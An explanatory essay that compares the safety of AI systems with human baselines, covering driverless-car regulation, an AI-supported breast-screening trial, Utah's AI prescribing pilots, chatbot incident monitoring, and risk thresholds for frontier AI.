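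The draft instead relies on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department reasons that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible, but a car can pass every behavioural test and still have a rare fault that no tester thought of. The Act does require ministers to check the fleet's actual performance every year.

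Human comparison data would have to come from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's headline 82% reduction in injury crashes would not qualify as it stands, because its benchmark is American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The reduction is closer to 73% against Goodall's model driver.

Two other parts of the Act are relevant to older drivers. If a car may hand control back to a person, ministers must aim to ensure that everyone who could legally take over, including disabled people, can notice the request and has time to respond, and that the car copes if they don't. Joan Spalding has no such guarantee with her Tesla. Ministers may also suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence, though they would be very unlikely to suspend an 85-year-old's licence for the same reason. Much of that difference is justified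 because automated vehicles share software.

None of this is in operation yet. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the principles. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects them to go before Parliament in 2027. Wolmar (2026) noted in *London is the big test for driverless cars* that the test cars in London still had safety drivers in October.

### The UN rules

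In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after release. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure.

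The rules come in two legal forms. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), UN Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027. The parallel global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

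Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would give manufacturers a lot of freedom in defining the competent driver. They could use a model of a reference driver, a list of good behaviours, or both, with no approach preferred. They would have to explain their choice and allow for national differences. A company could still pick the definition its car meets most easily, so the approving authority would need enough expertise to recognise when this had happened.

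### American rules

The United States has no federal rule on how safe an automated driver must be. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (July 2026) described Congress as failing to agree on oversight while the regulator withdrew voluntary safety programmes. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) proposed a federal reporting standard, which would at least supply the missing mileage data, and a public dashboard where anyone could compare automated and human crash rates under various conditions.

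California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public use. A company certifies, based on its own tests, that its cars are safe and can obey traffic law. The state can suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a formal notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

| Standard | Human it names | Proof it requires | Status in December 2026 |
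|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | Human driving in general | An expected fall in total harm | Recommendation from 2017 |
| UK Act | Careful and competent drivers | Good driving behaviour, then yearly monitoring | Principles still in draft |
| UN Regulation 185 | Competent and careful driver | Safety case, audit, tests and monitoring | Objection period still open |
| US federal rules | None | Self-certification of equipment, crash reports | In force |
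| California | None | The company's own certification | In force |

### Turning a good driver into numbers

UN Regulation 157, an older rule adopted in 2020, shows how a careful-driver standard can be made testable. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and call on a human to take over when they can't continue. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance includes a model of a skilled driver for establishing which collisions are preventable.

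Suppose another car cuts in. The model driver notices once it has drifted 0.375 metres sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The gap that this driver needs at the moment of noticing is

gap needed = (closing speed × 1.15 seconds) + distance closed while braking

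If the car cutting in is 20 km/h slower, the model driver needs a gap of 10 metres to avoid a collision, made up of 6.4 metres to react and 3.6 metres to brake. If it is 40 km/h slower, the driver needs about 24 metres. So when a car cuts in 12 metres ahead and 20 km/h slower, the collision is preventable and the automated system has to avoid it. At 8 metres, the model driver would crash too.

NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, has no such fixed delay. In the 2022 test on reconstructed fatal crashes, it avoided fewer crashes than Waymo's software and cut the risk of serious injury by 84%, compared with 93% for the software.

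The Regulation 157 driver shares NIEON's main weakness, since neither model accounts for slowing down before the danger appears. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to include such caution. Professional assessors ride with human drivers and rate them, and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges for things like following distance. So far the method covers only following another car on a motorway, and each country might need its own ranges.

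The word "competent" could also cover a wide range of skill. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with drivers good enough to begin training as driving examiners, a standard that few ordinary licence holders would meet.

### A driving test for software

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan have tried out a test that an independent body could give to automated cars before release. They applied it to Autoware, an open-source driving system, mostly in a simulation of the university's Mcity test track.

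One part resembles a human driving test, with 14 skills such as turning across traffic or responding to a pedestrian. Autoware passed six. A single collision was enough to fail a skill, so Autoware failed at turning left across oncoming traffic although it crashed in only 2.6% of runs. It also failed when pedestrians crossed the road away from a crossing, where it crashed in 79% of runs. Some of the cases were hard enough that people might have crashed too, so its score of six out of 14 doesn't show how Autoware compares with a human driver.

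The other part does make that comparison. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps among simulated road users, and the researchers made dangerous events far more common than in real life, then corrected for having done so:

weight of a crash = how often the event happens naturally ÷ how often it happens in the test

If another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 laps in ordinary traffic, and testers make it happen once in ten laps, they count each resulting crash as one ten-thousandth of a crash. Measured this way, the driving software Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have 3.00 per million miles.

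The simulation seems fairly realistic, since its human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles. But the researchers gave Autoware the true position of everything around it, so the result leaves out any mistakes its cameras and other sensors would have made. Autoware is also a research platform and may well be worse than commercial systems, so the result doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars are.

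A thousandfold gap disqualifies a system no matter which human driver it is compared with. The method would be less decisive for a car close to the human level, because small errors in the simulation could change the result. It is also good at finding faults. Autoware sometimes froze in a roundabout when another car edged in at a particular angle, which a test based on a fixed list of skills could easily have missed. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

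On the real track, a Tesla passed all ten of its trials, five for each of two skills. Even if the trials had been equally difficult, a car that failed a quarter of the time would pass all ten about once in 18 attempts. Liu and colleagues meant the track test only as a demonstration.

### Ten times as safe

In *Safety First, Always*, Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people injured or bereaved by crashes, proposes a "Gain & Guard Rule" for the full commercial deployment of automated vehicles. The vehicles would need death, injury and crash rates at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which they may operate. They would also have to be no worse than human drivers in any single condition, such as a particular type of road or weather.

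Changing Lanes, whose writer contributed to the framework and endorses it, argues that Waymo has already reached the tenfold level. That is true of only one of Waymo's measures. A percentage reduction converts as follows:

times as safe = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction)

Waymo is about 19 times as safe as human drivers for crashes with serious injuries, but only 5.6 times as safe for all injury crashes and 3.2 times as safe for police-reportable crashes, as counted by Teoh and colleagues. So it would fail the rule on both injuries and crashes.

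Waymo might keep failing a tenfold standard however well its cars drove. Human drivers would have had 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, so a tenfold reduction allows 102. Rear-end crashes alone account for nearly 90 of Waymo's 183, and in most rear-end crashes another driver hits the automated car. To pass, Waymo would have to eliminate nearly all of its other injury crashes. A tenfold rule for serious injuries, or for crashes the automated car could have prevented, would be a better test of the car.

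RAND's model supports the objection that waiting for a much safer car leads to more deaths. The framework addresses this with five stages, starting with simulation, and regulators decide when a company may advance. According to Changing Lanes, the framework suggests that pilot fleets could operate when they are twice and then four times as safe as human drivers.

The strength of this answer depends on how large a pilot is allowed to be. If the rule kept a fleet as safe as Waymo's from driving an extra 200 million miles for a year, and average drivers covered that distance instead, the city would have about 620 more injury crashes. If the fleet then returned ten times as safe as people, its improvement over the present level of safety would prevent about 59 crashes a year over the same distance, so it would take more than ten years to make up for the crashes caused by the delay. A tenfold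 threshold makes sense as a target with a deadline, or as a limit on companies that have shown little evidence of safety. But making it a condition for expanding Waymo's present fleet would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

### Never worse anywhere

The "guard" half of the rule addresses a weakness of averages, since a company could hide poor driving in the rain behind millions of good miles in the sun. Changing Lanes supports the guard but doubts that regulators could measure it, because deaths in any one setting are so rare. It proposes judging each setting by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic offences, with an agreed list of settings and minimum amounts of data.

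Testing safety by injury crashes instead of deaths would take far fewer miles. Ruling out a death rate worse than the human one takes about 275 million miles without a death. Ruling out a worse injury-crash rate takes only about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, given the human rate of 3.77 per million miles. Freeways would take more miles and need a separate benchmark, because injury crashes are rarer there. Researchers have begun to produce such benchmarks. For example, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, calculated human crash rates for freeways and for surface streets in several American cities.

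Waymo's conduct suggests the guard rule is workable. In November 2026 it temporarily stopped using motorways across the United States after a series of incidents (Robinson, 2026, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*), while its taxis kept running elsewhere. The rule would let a regulator require a restriction like that, however safe the fleet is on average.

The framework also requires a system to detect people equally well whatever their age, skin tone, body type or mobility aid. Testers could check this on a closed track, using dummies with walking frames and wheelchairs. They could do so long before crash records included enough collisions with older people to reveal a problem.

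### A fund for the injured

Families for Safe Streets wants anyone hurt by an automated vehicle to receive compensation immediately, without proving fault, up to a set limit. Companies could dispute any amount above the limit. The money would come from an industry-wide fund, and the companies, including carmakers, software firms and parts suppliers, would settle their shares among themselves afterwards. This would help a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk and can't tell whether a sensor or a map caused the injury.

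In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the group's policy counsel describes company contributions based on market share. Two companies that each had half the market would pay the same, even if one caused 10 injuries and the other 90. Changing Lanes objects that the safest company would subsidise the most dangerous one, and says the framework only briefly suggests adjusting contributions for risk. Airlines, the group's model, carry their own liability and compulsory insurance. Automatic compensation with compulsory insurance for each company would pay victims just as quickly and keep the cost of a crash with the company that caused it. A shared fund could then cover only companies that go bankrupt.

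### Is the human bar too low?

The group's counsel says measuring machines against human drivers is like judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard" and cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers.

Death rates with human drivers differ between countries. Koopman and Widen give one road death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. A car that halved the American death rate would still be about 30% deadlier than ordinary driving in Britain. The comparison shows that a rich country can have far fewer deaths per mile with people still at the wheel, but it doesn't prove that the British drive better, because their roads, speeds and cars differ as well.

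The American death rate has also fallen, from one per 74 million miles, or 1.35 per 100 million, to 1.10 per 100 million in 2025. A driverless car 10% safer than human drivers at the earlier rate would have had a death rate about 11% higher than theirs in 2025. Britain aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 65% by 2035. If it succeeds and traffic stays level, a car that only matches today's drivers will be nearly three times as dangerous as human drivers in 2035.

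Today's human crash rate is therefore a poor goal, though it still shows what to expect without driverless cars. Better roads and enforcement would lower that rate, and regulators should then use the lower figure. The British Act allows for this because its second aim compares road safety with what it would have been without driverless cars, and ministers can revise the principles.

Thresholds should therefore rise, but tying them to the crash rate of the people still driving could make the roads more dangerous. In the invented town where ninety drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and ten have 22, suppose those ten switch to a machine that has 3.6. The remaining drivers average 2, so the machine's crash rate is 80% higher than theirs. A regulator who banned it for that reason would put the ten most dangerous drivers back on the road. The benchmark should be how the machine's users would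 drive today without it.

Safer driverless cars are a reason to set a higher standard for new ones wherever people can use them. If Waymo serves a city, a newcomer half as safe might only draw passengers away from a safer car, and the regulator could reasonably keep it to a small pilot while it improves. In a village with no other service, the same newcomer would replace human drivers. Families for Safe Streets wants the requirement to rise eventually towards 100 times human safety. Over Waymo's mileage, that would allow ten injury crashes, far fewer than it now has from rear-end collisions alone, so no company could meet the limit until most of the cars behind its own were much safer too.

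## Human baselines for AI outside driving

Many disputes over Waymo's record are about the human benchmark, because nobody has randomly assigned trips to driverless cars and human drivers. Medical researchers can do the equivalent with patients, and in Sweden they have done so with more than 100,000 women.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested a system in which software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

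Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. They mainly wanted to compare interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the rates of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

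| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

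The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but allowing for chance, it could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to accept AI support if it could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did. It therefore shows that AI support doesn't miss many more cancers than two radiologists do, but not that it misses fewer.

The rise in sensitivity looks more impressive, but it needs some care, because

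sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without screening, and some might never have harmed anyone. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a cancer that would have stayed harmless could look much the same. Fewer cancers in the AI group at later screenings would make it clearer that the software found dangerous ones early.

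### What random assignment settles

The human benchmark in MASAI is the other half of the women, who attended the same screening programme in the same years and had their cancers diagnosed in the same way. Researchers studying Waymo's crashes had to estimate how many crashes went unreported and decide which neighbourhoods to compare, but MASAI required neither step. Random assignment also balances the groups, apart from chance differences, on things nobody measured, such as family history or how carefully women check themselves.

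Larger studies without random assignment can't rule out differences between the groups in the women screened or their radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. MASAI's similar result makes such differences less of a worry here. In Denmark, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% with AI. In MASAI's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, however, the rate was 1.5% in both groups, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The Danish improvement may be due to a different way of using AI, or to something else that changed.

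A randomised trial's result may not hold for other settings or products. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI could not save them a second reading. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in Norwegian data, up from 87.1%, but was no better at scoring interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send more cancers to a second radiologist. That is probably an improvement, but the trial did not test it. Waymo also updates its software, so safety results for one version may not apply to the next.

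### Doctors with AI, and AI alone

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The result measures the software and the radiologists together, much as a crash rate for supervised automation measures the car and its driver together, so it can't show how many cancers the software would miss by itself. The radiologists may have caught its mistakes, or they may have trusted a low score and looked less carefully.

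In another Swedish study, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist with AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250. That approach also keeps a person in the process, but some research tests software alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, describes a system that beat 61% of 101 radiologists on collections of test images. The system did not see the women's earlier mammograms, which a radiologist often can. But on records from ordinary screening, AI performed about as well as the radiologists had. The ordinary records are the better guide because test collections usually contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does.

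A direct test would randomly assign some women to have no radiologist read their mammograms. Researchers could start with the women whose mammograms get the lowest scores, because they are the least likely to be harmed by a mistake.

### Deploying while doctors check

A regulator can also let an AI system start work while doctors are still comparing its decisions with their own. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that Utah has allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. In the third, doctors review a sample each week.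 The AI can prescribe only approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne.

When a doctor and an AI assess the same patient, their judgments can be compared directly. Road data can't provide this comparison because nobody can put a human driver in the exact situation a driverless car faced, such as a child stepping out between two cars.

The early stages are good at catching common mistakes but poor at catching rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of seeing none among 500. Such a mistake would probably first appear after doctors had stopped checking every case, which seems tolerable for acne cream.

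The stakes are higher in an older Utah pilot, in which an AI called Doctronic renews about 190 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). That reason becomes weaker each time the review is relaxed. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) quotes experts who accept AI prescribing but want it to meet higher standards, like those for doctors, who train for years before getting a licence.

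The pilot received 2,317 renewal requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. The company says doctors agreed with its AI 97% of the time.

Whether 97% is good depends on how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, some of Utah's requirements may be too strict for any doctor to meet. For example, another company, Legion, must show more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000 (Utah Department of Commerce).

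Agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't show that renewals are good for patients' health, because both could overlook the same failing kidney. Researchers whom Nonalgorithmic cites found no public sign that Doctronic's system can see blood tests or doctors' notes, and some of the drugs need blood tests to be safe. Busy doctors presumably miss things too when they sign renewals, but the pilot's figures don't show how often. Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious incident, that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet, and that most measures of outcomes would come later. Utah could get much better evidence by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI or to an ordinary renewal, then counting side effects, hospital visits and days without medicine.

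### When a human comparison works

Breast screening is a good place to compare AI with humans because reading a mammogram is a defined task, radiologists still do it, and researchers know how many women were screened and can count the missed cancers and false alarms. Other uses of AI meet these conditions less well.

| Use of AI | Defined task | Countable harm | Known exposure | People who do the same task |
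|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Radiologists |
| Driverless taxis | Yes | Mostly | Only where companies publish mileage | Drivers on the same streets |
| Renewing prescriptions | Yes | Disagreements so far, not illness | Yes | Doctors |
| Answering suicidal users | Loosely | Rarely | Rough estimates | Friends, helplines or nobody |
| Helping with cyberattacks | No | Partly | No | Other criminals |

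A general-purpose chatbot writes code, drafts letters and gives medical advice, so it has no single human baseline. The practical approach is to compare it with human performance separately for each use.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm per exposure, the equivalent of a crash rate, for two periods and comparing them. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both rise.

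Their main example is American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Raw incident counts are almost useless here. A search of one public database found 2 harmful events for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, mostly because two 2025 entries described large numbers of users or chatbots instead of individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other data. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers inferred from its published test results that the share of bad replies fell from about 60% to 8% by late 2025. Applying these figures to all chatbots gave 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024 and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025, so the total rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

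The direction may well be right, but the levels are probably wrong. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so chatbots may do better in ordinary ones. Other companies' products may also be better or worse than OpenAI's, and a bad reply does not necessarily lead to injury. Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that the trend is "mitigating" at only 59%.

Mengesha and colleagues' framework compares AI with its own past rather than with people. They also apply it to automated vehicles, whose reported incidents nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025 while incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. That shows improvement, but a regulator would still need a human benchmark counted in the same way. For chatbots used by suicidal people, it is hard even to choose the human baseline. The same error rate could do harm if the chatbot replaces a trained helpline worker, but be an improvement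 for someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents.

Setting a baseline is even harder for deliberate misuse. Researchers tried to estimate how many large financial firms suffered data breaches because of AI-enabled attacks, but gave up. In the best available source, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Nobody records which attacks used AI, and most failed attacks go unreported.

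### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Governments worry most about the largest possible harms. California's law on frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, and New York's will do the same from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires anyone to publish these reports. Even if every report were published, regulators would hope to see very few, so any risk limit has to rest on estimates made in advance.

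In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish two kinds of limit. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as giving a beginner useful help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns how much harm to expect. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to check, so they recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

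Their example limits the risk a model adds beyond existing means, often called marginal risk:

added risk = risk with the model − risk without it

This is the closest equivalent to a human baseline for misuse, because criminals can already use search engines and textbooks and get help from other criminals. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 without the model and 1.5 in 1,000 with it. The model then adds 500 expected deaths a year. A developer could truthfully say that most of the danger existed before the model, but that would not excuse the additional deaths.

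Researchers can answer part of the question by randomly assigning volunteers to use either a model or only the internet, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. This measures how much the model helps, but not how many people would want to use it for an attack.

Updating the baseline makes the standard stricter on the roads but looser for other AI models. If each new model may be 5% riskier than what is already available, 20 successive models could raise the risk to 2.7 times its original level without breaking the rule. Regulators should therefore measure added risk from a fixed date.

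### Harms far larger than one person could cause

Suppose workers in some job accidentally kill 1,000 people a year, and an AI system that replaces them kills 100. But each year the system also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people. That risk adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, bringing the total to 10,100, about ten times the number the workers caused. A regulator who monitored the system for 20 years would have a 99.8% chance of seeing no disaster, only 900 fewer deaths each year.

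A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ten such years rule out only a yearly chance above 26%, at 95% confidence. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve the problem, because copies of one model share their faults, so a billion harmless conversations are not a billion independent tests. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes a mild example of a shared failure, in which 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote operations centre and trapped a driver in a traffic jam. An attacker who has not yet tried, or an ability that no earlier version had, might trigger a much worse failure.

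A driver's mistake can do terrible harm, as at West Portal, where a driver killed four people, but it can't kill a million. Crash rates can therefore leave out disasters on that scale.

One reply is that people and institutions do cause catastrophes. Governments have started wars that killed tens of millions of people and pursued policies that led to famine. Comparing AI with a harmless humanity is the mistake that Demsetz described. A system that could do harm on this scale is more fairly compared with a government, an army or a laboratory, and the human baseline is then well above zero. An AI system could also save lives by helping a government avoid a war, possibly more lives than all the driverless cars built so far.

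This argument is right about the baseline, but the baseline is hard to turn into a benchmark. Catastrophes are few, their causes differ, and nobody knows what measure of exposure to divide them by. AI also usually wouldn't replace the institutions responsible, such as armies and governments. They would have AI as well, so its risk would add to theirs unless it made them safer. Large human crimes have also needed thousands of people to cooperate, and some refused or gave warnings. If software did their work, that check could disappear.

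A human baseline can therefore be enough when something outside the software limits the worst harm it can do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only approved acne treatments, so even if it failed with every patient at once, nobody would expect mass deaths. If a company gave the same AI access to a laboratory that makes DNA to order, its record with acne would not help us judge the new danger.
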